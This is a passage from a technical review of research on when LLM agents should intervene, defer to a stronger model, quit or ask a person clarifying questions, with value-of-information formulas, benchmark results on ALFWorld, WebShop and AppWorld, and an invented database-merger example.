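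which is positive only if p is greater than d / (r + d). On ALFWorld, the simulated household, a pilot with Qwen-3-8B gave r ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%, so intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of tasks. It failed 89% of them, and in the full test the warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even perfect failure prediction would have added only four to eight points, because the interventions themselves so often went wrong.

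Higher uncertainty sometimes predicts that extra computation will help less. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared token entropy with the benefit of extra computation, such as trying out several actions before choosing one. On FEVER, a fact-checking task, higher entropy went with less benefit for Phi-3.5 (a correlation of −0.16) and more benefit for Llama-3.1 (+0.43). They attribute this to different causes of high entropy. Comparing actions helps when several would work, but when the agent lacks evidence, more attempts from the same position rarely supply it. In the merger, sampling the first agent ten more times would not give it the order histories. Where the signal was strong, a rule that assumed the wrong direction for the correlation lowered success by 23 to 37 points and left the agent worse off than with no extra computation. Their method, DIAL,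 learns the direction separately for each combination of task and model.

### Running every option from the same point

Ordinary logs record what happened after the action the planner took, but not what would have happened after the others. To find out, Zhang and colleagues replayed trajectories up to a chosen point and then ran every option from there. On ALFWorld, the options were to let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. Success was worth 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, with deductions of 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step. The agents were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small by current standards.

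The researchers used the results of these branches to train a controller that picks one option based on the information available so far. The controller runs no trial branches when the system is in use. They scored it by regret, the utility of the best branch minus that of the branch it chose, averaged over the test points. They then changed only what the predictor was trained to predict, keeping the input, the type of predictor and the search for thresholds the same.

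| What the predictor learned to predict | Regret |
|---|---|
| Whether carrying on fails | 0.513 |
| Utility of carrying on | 0.451 |
| Whether the handoff succeeds | 0.124 |
| Advantage of the handoff over carrying on | 0.152 |
| Utility of the handoff | 0.094 |
| Utility of both, used together | 0.069 |

The last row also needed a different decision rule because it supplies two numbers instead of one. The advantage itself did worse than the utility of the handoff, probably because quitting was also an option. An advantage near zero can mean that the agent and the expert would both succeed or that both would fail, and quitting makes sense only if both would fail.

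The failure score in these experiments was reasonably good, with an AUROC of 0.74 and a calibration error of 0.06. But among points with a score above 0.7, the handoff was best 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time, with the two mixed across the whole range. As the argument predicts, recalibrating the agent's stated confidence with a smooth correction reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left regret at 0.318.

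These offline comparisons handed off to an oracle expert, the simulator's built-in planner, which finds a solution and carries it out unless none is left or the steps run out. Real tasks don't come with such a planner. When the expert took random steps 10% to 40% of the time, learning from intervention outcomes still gave lower regret than learning from failures. When the expert stopped after two or three steps, the single intervention scores did worse than the failure score on average, and only the pair of utilities still did better. Each weaker expert had only six runs, so the individual figures are rough.

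The online test replaced the oracle with GPT-5.4, which took over the task for good after a handoff. On 300 new ALFWorld tasks, a system that intervened on failure risk handed over 48% of episodes and succeeded in 37%. The controller trained on intervention outcomes handed over 35% and succeeded in 45%. The success rate was 40% when every episode was handed over and 24% when none was. On net utility, which penalizes a failure as much as it rewards a success, the controller scored 0.020. That was much better than the failure-based system's −0.146, but only slightly better than the −0.010 that quitting at the first decision would have scored. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from better handoffs and how much from knowing when to quit.

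The gains were small on reasoning tasks, where the intervention was to have the same model work out its answer again with a tool. Regret fell from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, where the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues then recalculated the results as if the intervention always produced the right answer. The gain on GSM8K rose from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the second attempt had been too weak for careful timing to matter much. On HotpotQA it rose only from 0.043 to 0.052, so the failure score may already have contained most of the information useful to the controller.

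### Finding the step where help works

The comparisons so far are between options at one point in a run, but a planner also has to decide when to step in. *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by intervening at every step except the last in 1,864 trajectories and running each continuation to the end. This produced about 82,000 continuations, or 44 per trajectory. The agents were Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, running on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated online store) and AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps.

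Each intervention inserted one message into the agent's context. Li and colleagues tried four mechanisms:

- the agent's own reflection on its progress
- a critic's findings after checking the work in a copy of the environment
- a next action written by a stronger model, as in the deferral method ReDAct
- advice based on a note about mistakes the agent had made on other tasks

They also calculated 14 uncertainty signals at each step. On AppWorld, a classifier that used all of them over a completed run detected failures with an AUROC of up to 0.73. An AUROC of 0.73 means that the classifier gives a failed run a higher risk than a successful one about 73% of the time. This is useful, but the classifier still makes many mistakes, and an unnecessary intervention can spoil a run that was going well. Intervening at a random step of a successful AppWorld run lowered the task score, on a scale from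 0 to 1, by up to 0.14 on average for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, depending on the mechanism.

The signals were much worse at finding the step where an intervention would help. Within failed runs, Li and colleagues compared each signal's ranking of the steps with a ranking by the measured gain from the advice based on past mistakes. The best signal was P(True), the model's own judgement of its answer, with a median rank correlation of only 0.15. P(True) was also among the weakest signals for detecting failed runs with Gemma, and with Qwen it was slightly worse than chance. A developer who chose a signal by how well it detected failed runs would therefore have rejected the one that best indicated where to intervene.

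The best place to intervene need not be where the agent went wrong, either. A model that reviewed the runs in hindsight usually placed the first error of a recoverable run in its last third, but the most helpful interventions came in the middle. Intervening at a step judged incorrect helped less than intervening at one judged correct. The best place also differed between mechanisms, whose rankings of the steps in a run correlated at only 0.02 to 0.19. There was somewhat more agreement on which runs could be saved.

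### Limiting harm to runs that would succeed

Li and colleagues used the measured outcomes to train a monitor called VoS, for "value of steering". At each step, it uses the 14 signals and the step number to predict how much the advice based on past mistakes would change the final score. It intervenes only if the predicted gain reaches a threshold, which depends on how many successful runs the developer is willing to disturb.

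To set the threshold, the monitor records the highest predicted gain in each successful training run. With a harm budget of 10% and 100 such runs, it places the threshold so that only ten of the recorded gains reach it. The system tries budgets of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% and keeps the one with the best overall score on the training data. The budget is a target that the system may miss on new runs, since they may differ from the training runs.

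Offline, VoS can roll a finished run back to the most promising step. Online, it intervenes at the first step that reaches the threshold. It improved on the unaided agent in all 12 combinations of task, model and mode, by 7.8 points on average, and beat the strongest of five earlier triggers in 11 of them. Two of the five, from ReDAct and the confidence-based method Agentic UQ, use a threshold on a single signal, and on AppWorld they gained at most half as much as VoS. The gain from VoS varied widely by task, at about 16 points on ALFWorld, 5 on WebShop and 3 on AppWorld, and only about one point with Qwen on AppWorld.

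The monitor's limit on harm and its training on measured gains both seem to matter. Without the limit, VoS gained less in nine of the 12 settings. Intervening once in every run lowered Qwen's score on AppWorld by 9.9 points. When the researchers trained the monitor to predict failure instead of the gain from stepping in, its offline score with Gemma on AppWorld was 69.3%, hardly better than the unaided agent's 69.0%. Training on the measured gains raised it to 73.4%. The difference was smaller online, where the monitor scored 72.5% when trained to predict failure and 73.6% when trained on gains.

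Some of the improvement came from running the agent again. Li and colleagues also restarted runs from the same steps without adding a message, and subtracted the change this produced. On ALFWorld, this reduced the offline gain from 25.9 points to 17.3 for Qwen and from 10.7 to 5.0 for Gemma. On AppWorld, Qwen's online gain disappeared. VoS was still the best trigger in 10 of the 12 settings. Even so, a developer should compare any intervention with a plain retry before adding a critic or an adviser.

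Another way to limit false alarms is to collect evidence over several steps. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that learns simple rules from past runs, such as one that applies when the agent has repeated an earlier action and the tool call has failed. The evidence for intervening rises at each step where a rule applies and falls at each step where none does, and the monitor intervenes when the evidence passes a set limit. They prove bounds on false alarms and missed cases, provided that new runs resemble the old ones. In a test with a small coding agent, stopping flagged runs saved 34% of the tokens, and the share of finished outputs that were correct rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. But the monitor also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded, and since stopping a run can't rescue it, the agent solved fewer problems overall. Whether the saving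 justifies this loss depends on the price of tokens and the value of a solved problem. The monitor uses neither, and it learns only whether a run needed intervention, without estimating what the intervention would achieve.

### What can be replayed

To measure an intervention advantage directly, a developer has to return the agent and its environment to the same point more than once. This is easy in a text game but harder with real tools, because repeating an action may repeat its effects. *Belayer* (2026), a system that recovers interrupted training runs, restores the files, the running programs and the model's context from the same moment, and keeps agents from changing anything outside a sandbox. A developer could rerun the database planner from the same point in this way, using copies of the two databases, but could not take back an email to a customer or ask the employee a question again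 as though for the first time.

The model may not repeat its choices. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that hosted models can give different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting that always takes the most probable token, because rounding in the calculations depends on how the provider groups requests. Shah's tool therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the original action, and it runs each branch several times to get a distribution of outcomes. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one run per branch was mostly enough. When they repeated the branches five times at 72 points on ALFWorld, the best option changed at 4.2% of those points.

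The environment can vary too. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which branches software tasks to train coding agents, discarded 6.8% of the candidate tasks because their tests did not give the same result on three runs. Creating and running the branches was also the largest part of the added training time. For Zhang and colleagues, running both the continuation and the handoff from a point took about twice as long as running the continuation alone, and replaying to points in the middle of an episode took up to 17 hours per run. In a version with four options, they retained 92% of the gain with a quarter of the extra branches by branching only where the predictor was most uncertain. Once trained, the controller takes 1.4 milliseconds to decide.

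A developer who can't branch from the middle of a run can still run a pilot. Vasudev and colleagues suggest doing 50 tasks with and without the intervention and counting how many failures it repairs and how many successes it spoils. This requires two complete runs of each task but no branching. The result is an average for the whole system, so a developer can use it to decide whether to switch the intervention on, but not when to use it within a run. The estimates may also be rough. In the ALFWorld pilot, the agent succeeded only about 11% of the time, which left few successes for estimating how often the intervention spoils one.

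A company that merges its customer databases only once does not have 50 earlier mergers to test on, so its planner has to work with estimates of what a wrong merge, a copy and an hour of the employee's time are worth. Crude estimates can still settle the choice. In the invented figures, the loss from a wrong merge without a copy would have to fall from 400 to below about 50 before carrying on became better than keeping a copy.

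## Asking a person: whether, when and in what order

In the invented figures for the merger, merging with a copy was worth 70, and asking the employee about the email rule first was worth 92, before deducting anything for the asking itself. The 92 depends on the employee knowing the answer and replying before the planner has to act. A real reply may be wrong or late, and other agents may be waiting for the same employee.

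### What an answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the general calculation. Let θ stand for whatever the planner doesn't know, b(θ) for the probability it gives each possibility, and U(θ, a) for the result of action a if θ is true. A planner that acts now chooses the action with the highest expected result:

V(b) = max_a Σ b(θ) U(θ, a).

If it asks question q instead, it hears answer y with probability p(y | q, b), revises its beliefs to b_y, and chooses again. With a cost of c for asking, the net value of the question is

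Σ p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b) − c,

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The value of information is this figure before subtracting c. The planner should ask the question with the highest net value if that is above zero, and otherwise act.

Suppose the employee is right about the email rule 90% of the time, whether or not the rule is safe. The employee approves the rule with probability 0.74. It is then 97% likely to be safe, and the planner merges but still keeps a copy. If the employee rejects the rule, which has probability 0.26, the planner uses the slower method, worth 60. The expected result is 82.8, so the employee's answer is worth 12.8 instead of 22.

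Asking an employee who is right only 60% of the time has no value, because the reply would change the planner's confidence but not its action. Even if the employee rejected the rule, the rule would still be 73% likely to be right, and merging with a copy would still be worth slightly more than the slower method.

Leaving aside the burden of asking, the value of information can't be negative, because the planner could always ignore the answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a planner that updates its beliefs correctly, provided that asking doesn't change the available actions or their results. Waiting for a reply can break that condition, for example if the sales staff keep adding customers to the old database in the meantime.

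### Why the most uncertain matter can wait

Suppose the planner also doesn't know whether the employee wants phone numbers stored with country codes. Both answers seem equally likely, and having to convert the numbers afterwards would be a loss of 2. Measured by entropy, the planner is more uncertain about this (1 bit) than about the email rule (0.72 bits). But a reply about country codes would save 2 half the time, so it is worth only 1, while a reliable reply about the email rule is worth 22. A planner that asked about whatever it was least sure of would interrupt the employee to ask about country codes.

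The value of a question also depends on what the result is for. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the example of a user who asks for a picture of a family at breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the wood probably matters more.

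Many systems nevertheless choose questions by expected information gain, the expected fall in entropy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that this is a special case of the calculation above, in which the only reward is the logarithm of the probability the planner assigns to the truth. That reward suits a guessing game better than it suits a company merging its databases, which wants correct records.

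### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues have the model estimate the probabilities that the formula needs. For each of a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, the model predicts how the person would reply under each possibility, then re-estimates its beliefs after each imagined reply. The developer supplies the value of each outcome and the penalty for asking a question.

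The experiments used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases, predicting which flight a traveller would choose, and shopping from an incomplete request. They compared the method with asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. A correct animal guess earned a reward of 1, and a correct diagnosis earned 10.

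When to stop asking depends on the stakes, which are lower in the animal game than in the diagnosis. In the game, the value calculation stopped after eight questions with the right answer, an alpaca, at only 55% confidence. A 90% confidence threshold would have required nine more questions to reach the same answer. In the diagnosis, the threshold stopped after nine questions with the wrong disease, while the value calculation continued for four more and found the right one.

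Dong and colleagues also varied the penalty for asking a question, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on the animal and diagnosis tasks together. At each penalty, they compared the method with the best alternative, which they found by trying several settings.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Score of best alternative | Score of value calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
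| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | No questions | 0 | −0.96 |

Beating the best alternative at the lower costs is a good result, because a developer would not know in advance which setting to use. At the two highest costs the method did worse, and at 0.20 it would have done better never to ask. This may be because it selects the question with the highest estimated value, and the highest of several rough estimates is likely to be too high. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, it scored 14.14 against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold, but a fixed long list of questions scored 14.40, since choosing questions carefully gains little when the cost of asking is so low.

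Acting can also produce information, since a user's correction to a draft may be as useful as an answer to a question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method, REVOIR, compares asking first with acting first and being corrected afterward. In their question-answering test, REVOIR kept five weighted guesses at what the user meant and simulated the user's reply under each. It penalized each option according to how many words the user had to read and write.

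The test had 380 cases, each pairing one of 200 ambiguous questions with one thing the user might have meant. REVOIR with the small model Llama-3.1-8B reached a correctness of 0.55 after asking a simulated user 5.6 questions on average. A version that maximised information gain asked up to nine questions and stayed below 0.54, because it kept asking after more certainty had stopped improving the answer. When the user could correct answers, REVOIR relied on those corrections and reached 0.56 to 0.57 with only two to four questions and corrections in total. These differences in correctness are small. An ordinary agent that decided for itself when to ask scored 0.54 with 3.8 questions, about the same as REVOIR with a similar number.

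The advantage was larger on ADAPT, where an agent prepares meals for a simulated user with unstated preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Having GPT-5.4-mini think for longer was no substitute on the ambiguous questions. At higher reasoning settings, it asked very little, and its answers improved only slightly and unevenly.

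Both methods plan only one question ahead, so they can miss a question that is useful only because of the follow-up it allows. The employee who maintains the order table can't settle the email rule, but may know someone who can. Training a model over whole conversations can reward such questions. M R and colleagues removed details from full image descriptions and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user who knew the full version. The reward was the share of missing details recovered. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained model helped people match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

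### Noticing that the request is unclear

A planner can't calculate the value of a question about a gap it hasn't noticed. Matsnev proposes a separate rating of request uncertainty to reveal such gaps. The agent gives this rating before it chooses an action. It must ask a question if the rating reaches 0.5, but low confidence in the action alone doesn't trigger one.

Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld and ran five models on 100 tasks from each. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's clarification requests that came on tasks with missing details) and recall (the share of those tasks on which it asked). Averaged over the models, the separate rating scored 0.68 on ALFWorld and 0.455 on WebShop. Across both benchmarks, it scored 0.21 to 0.28 higher than two methods that used a single confidence score.

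These scores look less impressive when compared with asking every time. Because half the tasks were incomplete, an agent that always asked would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1, an F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of 50%. The method's average accuracy was 68% on ALFWorld but only 49% on WebShop, so it helped the agents recognise missing details in household chores but not in shopping requests.

The threshold also needs tuning. For DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 improved F1 on ALFWorld from 0.72 to 0.88 but reduced F1 on WebShop from 0.61 to 0.19. The extra rating also lowered task success. Across all the models and benchmarks, the average was 27.0%, against 28.6% with a plain confidence score, and for DeepSeek on ALFWorld it fell from 54% to 23%. Matsnev found that agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on the action.

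An agent may discover that it needs to ask a person something only after it has started work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this with coding and database tasks in which some information is missing, ambiguous or contradictory, and the agent has to explore before it can find the problem. When frontier models had to decide for themselves whether to ask, none recovered more than a fraction of the performance they had with full information. Training a 32-billion-parameter model improved both its questions and its success rate, and the gains carried over between the two domains.

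### How the value of an answer changes during the work

A planner that notices missing information halfway through a task may already have done work that the person's answer will undo. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an answer helps at different points in a task. It used 84 task variants from *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes one or more pieces of information from complete tasks. The missing information could be the goal (what to deliver), an input (where the data is), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context.

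In 6,048 runs, the agent received the full request, an incomplete request, or an incomplete request followed partway through by the missing information, in a message that began with words like "By the way". The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions the same model normally took with the full request. The agent could not ask for the information, so the experiment measured how much the answer helped separately from the agent's ability to notice that information was missing.

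Gulati and colleagues expected the value to fall with commitment. They propose the bound

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t)),

where C(t) is the fraction of the actions so far that depend on the missing information. Read literally, this is too strict. If every action depends on the goal, C equals 1 after the first action and an answer is worth nothing from then on. Dividing by the number of actions in the whole task would avoid this. The bound also assumes that the agent can't undo anything it has done.

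The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, plus DeepSeek V3.2 for the tool-use tasks only. Each figure below is the share of task-model pairs in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Task and missing information | Pairs | Full request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, goal | 18 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
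| Tool use, input | 28 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Tool use, constraint | 23 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Tool use, context | 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coding, goal | 21 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Coding, input | 24 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Coding, constraint | 31 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
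| Coding, context | 12 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Office work, goal | 65 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Office work, input | 50 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

On the tool-use tasks, supplying a missing goal helped most when it was done early. An answer given 10% of the way through restored almost all the lost performance, but by 70% the agents did no better than with no answer. In one task, a user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, but the agents defaulted to JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. When the clarification came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. By 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

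Gulati and colleagues conclude that asking about missing inputs stays valuable until about halfway through a task. The evidence for this on tool use is thin, since the gain at 30% and 50% is 0.03, or about one of the 28 pairs. Still, it is plausible that asking about inputs loses value more slowly than asking about goals, because agents can discover inputs more easily by exploring. In one of the tasks, the request mentioned "the customer database" without naming the table, and the agents found the right table this way.

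The coding results contradict the abstract's stronger claim that any type of clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. A constraint supplied 90% of the way through gave a score of 0.68, against 0.56 with no answer, and late goals and inputs also helped. The clearest support for the claim comes from tool use, where a missing input supplied at 90% gave a score of 0.25, against 0.33 with no answer. A late answer may disrupt work that was going well. One agent, told halfway through that a budget report should be in thousands, introduced rounding errors while converting finished figures.

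The decline in the coding scores looks flatter because some of the tasks normally took a single action, which made all five injection times the same for those tasks. Several coding scores were also higher than with the full request, perhaps by chance or because a separate message is easier to notice. The office tasks were so difficult that timing had little visible effect, and no agent completed any office task with a missing constraint.

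Late answers also wasted more work. The share of actions taken before the answer that did not appear in runs with the full request rose from 0% to 21.7% on office work and from 38.4% to 52.9% on tool use. This measure overstates the waste, since an agent may learn something useful by exploring a database even if an agent with the full request would not have needed to look.

In the merger, the planner should ask the employee at the start whether they want one record per person or one per paying account, because the whole plan depends on it. It can run a few queries to find the table with the current email addresses before asking where it is.

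### When models ask on their own

Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions on seven office tasks with missing information, in which the agent could ask a simulated user questions. The prompt warned the agent that critical information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

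The paper classes GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but the 52% figure alone doesn't show this because every task lacked something, although agents could complete some of them anyway. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than Claude (3% against 11%), but the two differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to asking. *LHAW* has a more useful measure, the improvement in performance per question.

### Searching and working while a question waits

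Besides asking or acting, an agent can often look for the answer itself or do other work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that each lack one fact and share one person they can ask. In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the fact, or wait. It can also submit a question, continue while the question is pending, and withdraw it if a search succeeds first. The person is available in any period with probability a and answers at most one question per period.

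Let p be the probability that the fact is in the records, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

For p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. If it fails, the second succeeds with probability 0.21, and if that fails too, the third succeeds with probability 0.14, because each failure makes it more likely that the fact isn't there.

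Suppose the agent has asked, has no other work, and finds the person unavailable. Another search is then worth its cost c if

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c,

where η is the cost of the person's time to answer and w the cost of each period of delay. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods. With η = w = 1, a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the agent should continue until five searches have failed.

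When to ask depends on the penalty for the interruption itself. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three if it is 8.

Wang and colleagues show that having other work to do can give an agent more reason to ask early. Suppose one search settles whether the fact is in the records, with a 50% chance that it is. A search carries a penalty of 0.1, the interruption, the answer and each period of delay carry a penalty of 1 each, and the person is available half the time. The expected total penalties are as follows.

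| Other work remaining | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

If the agent has no other work, searching first carries a penalty of 1.1 for the search and the period it takes. The search fails half the time, which adds a penalty of 4 for the interruption, the answer and an average wait of two periods. If the agent has other work, a search delays that work, while a person's reply takes none of the agent's time, so the agent should ask straight away. If the person is available, the agent does its other work until the answer arrives. Otherwise, it searches.

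This depends on the agent being able to withdraw the question. If asking meant giving up the search, the agent in the second row would do better to search first, at a cost of 3.60. Being able to withdraw the question reduces the cost to 3.55, but the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. A company that judged its agents by how seldom they asked would prefer searching first, despite its higher cost.

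The merger planner, for example, can send its question about the email rule, then copy both databases and check the order histories while the employee is in a meeting.

### One person, several agents

If several agents need answers from the same person, each answer delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no score based only on a task's own features can always give the best order. A system that first asks the most urgent question, or the one a search is least likely to answer, can therefore choose a worse order.

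Their example has three tasks and a person who is always available. Task A has a delay cost of 4 per period and a 75% chance that a search finds the answer. Task B has a delay cost of 1 per period and a 10% chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected total cost of 6.10, compared with 6.135 for answering B first.

Adding task C, which has a delay cost of 0.5 and which only the person can resolve, changes the best order for A and B, even though neither task has changed. Answering B first is now better, at 7.36 against 7.65. While the person answers B, there is a good chance that A will be resolved without them, which leaves them free for C. If they answered A first, B and C would probably both have to wait.

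The best order for a large group takes too long to compute exactly, so Wang and colleagues approximate it from pairs. They calculate the lowest expected cost of each task when it has a person to itself, and of each pair of tasks when they share one person. The pair's cost minus the two individual costs is the extra cost of sharing. For example, if two agents can only wait, their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the extra cost is 2. At each step, their Pairwise Coordination Policy estimates future costs by adding the individual and extra costs, then chooses the searches and questions with the lowest expected total.

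On 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks, the policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average and 1.87% more at worst. It cost 18% less than always asking and 29% less than searching once before asking. Most of that saving came from weighing search against asking within each task, since a version that did this but ignored the competition between tasks for the person was 1.24% above the optimum. Using the pairwise costs saved more in larger groups, rising from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

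Wang and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol carry out purchasing tasks in groups of four, with a scripted person who knew each missing delivery limit. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, the pairwise policy saved 11.2% compared with the version that ignored competition. The model had predicted a similar saving of 9.4%, though the actual saving varied widely across the ten groups. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, the two versions made the same choices, so the pairwise policy saved nothing.

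The model assumes that every answer is correct, that a successful search returns the right fact, and that the agent recognises it. The purchasing agents recognised the right fact in all 91 successful searches, but the documents made this easy. The policy also needs good estimates of its inputs. When its estimate of the person's availability was 0.2 too low, it did slightly worse on average than the version that ignored competition, and in one group it cost 10% more than the optimum.

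People also don't usually answer questions one at a time at random moments. An employee may answer several in one sitting, so it would help to have them ready beforehand. The agents in the model never proceed on a guess, but the merger planner could if it kept a copy of both databases.

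## Handing the decision to a stronger model, or declining to act

A stronger model can reply at any hour and help several agents at once, so the planner doesn't have to wait for the employee. But it usually costs more per token, and its only information about what the employee wants is what the request contains.

### Deferring one step at a time

*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) pairs a small, cheap model with a large, expensive one. At each step, the small model writes out its reasoning and then, in a separate call, proposes an action. The system computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities of the action's tokens. If the score is at or below a threshold, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the system discards the proposal, and the large model reasons from scratch and chooses an action, which the agent takes without further checks. The small model resumes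 at the next step.

The score that worked best as a trigger, which the paper calls perplexity, is the average negative log probability of the action's L tokens:

u = −(1/L) Σ log p(yᵢ).

If every token had a probability of 0.9, the score is about 0.11. At 0.5 it is about 0.69.

To decide whether to measure uncertainty on the action or the reasoning, Piatrashyn and colleagues ran Qwen3-80B on 100 ALFWorld tasks and had GPT-5.2 label each of the 2,411 steps as helpful or not. Three measures separated helpful from unhelpful steps better when computed on the action than on the reasoning, with AUROCs of 0.684 versus 0.616 for perplexity, 0.710 versus 0.596 for mean token entropy, and 0.704 versus 0.682 for the probability of the whole sequence. The action is a single command from a list, but the model can word its reasoning in many ways, which probably adds noise to the reasoning scores. Methods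 that compare repeated samples reached at most 0.671 on actions. Perplexity was the weakest of the three measures at detecting bad steps but the best trigger for intervening. In the VoS experiments, too, the best detector was not the best guide to where to intervene.

The developer sets the threshold τ by choosing how many large-model calls to allow per run (five in these experiments). The small model first works alone on 100 calibration tasks, and every score it produces is a candidate for τ. The system picks the candidate that the scores exceed about five times per run. Since the calibration runs averaged 24 steps, this puts about a fifth of the scores above τ. This procedure needs no labels and no calls to the large model.

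Once the large model starts making decisions, however, it leads to situations that the small model might not have reached alone. This changes the distribution of the small model's later scores, so the number of deferrals can miss the target. With GPT-5.2 on ALFWorld, the system deferred 3.6 times per run instead of the target of five. Deferring at random steps, which doesn't use the scores, also fell short at 3.7, so shorter runs may explain most of the gap. Piatrashyn and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during a warm-up period with deferral switched on.

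### How much the trigger adds

The main tests used 400 ALFWorld tasks and 200 MiniGrid tasks, in which an agent on a grid has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The small model was Qwen3-80B. The table gives success rates with perplexity as the trigger.

| Task and large model | Small model alone | Deferral at random steps | Deferral at uncertain steps | Large model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
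| ALFWorld, GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 77.0% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-480B | 68.3% | 76.0% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| MiniGrid, GPT-5.2 | 85.5% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| MiniGrid, Qwen3-235B | 85.5% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 92.5% |

On ALFWorld, the combination did about as well as GPT-5.2 alone with 15% as many calls to it (1,447 instead of 9,898). Most of the 12.5-point gain over the small model came from using GPT-5.2 at all, since random deferral gained 8.7 points. The trigger added only 3.8, which could be chance. But it beat random deferral in all four rows, and with GPT-5.2 on MiniGrid it also used fewer large-model calls (697 against 892).

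The 400 ALFWorld runs cost $9.22 with the small model alone, $14.15 with random deferral, $16.25 with the trigger and $45.21 with GPT-5.2 alone. The trigger cost more than random deferral because the small model was most uncertain late in failing runs, when the large model had a longer history to read. Triggered calls averaged about 2,900 input tokens, compared with 2,200 for random ones. The late timing also meant that help often came when few steps were left.

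The approach seems to depend on a small model that needs only occasional help, because a good step from a stronger model achieves little if the weaker one goes wrong again straight afterwards. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) tested a similar method with smaller models. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded 12.7% of the time and Qwen3.6-27B 50.7%, while deferring single steps to the larger model gave 31.3%. On DABench, a set of data-analysis tasks, the two models were closer, at 59.7% and 68.7%, and deferral reached 67.2%, one task short of the larger model.

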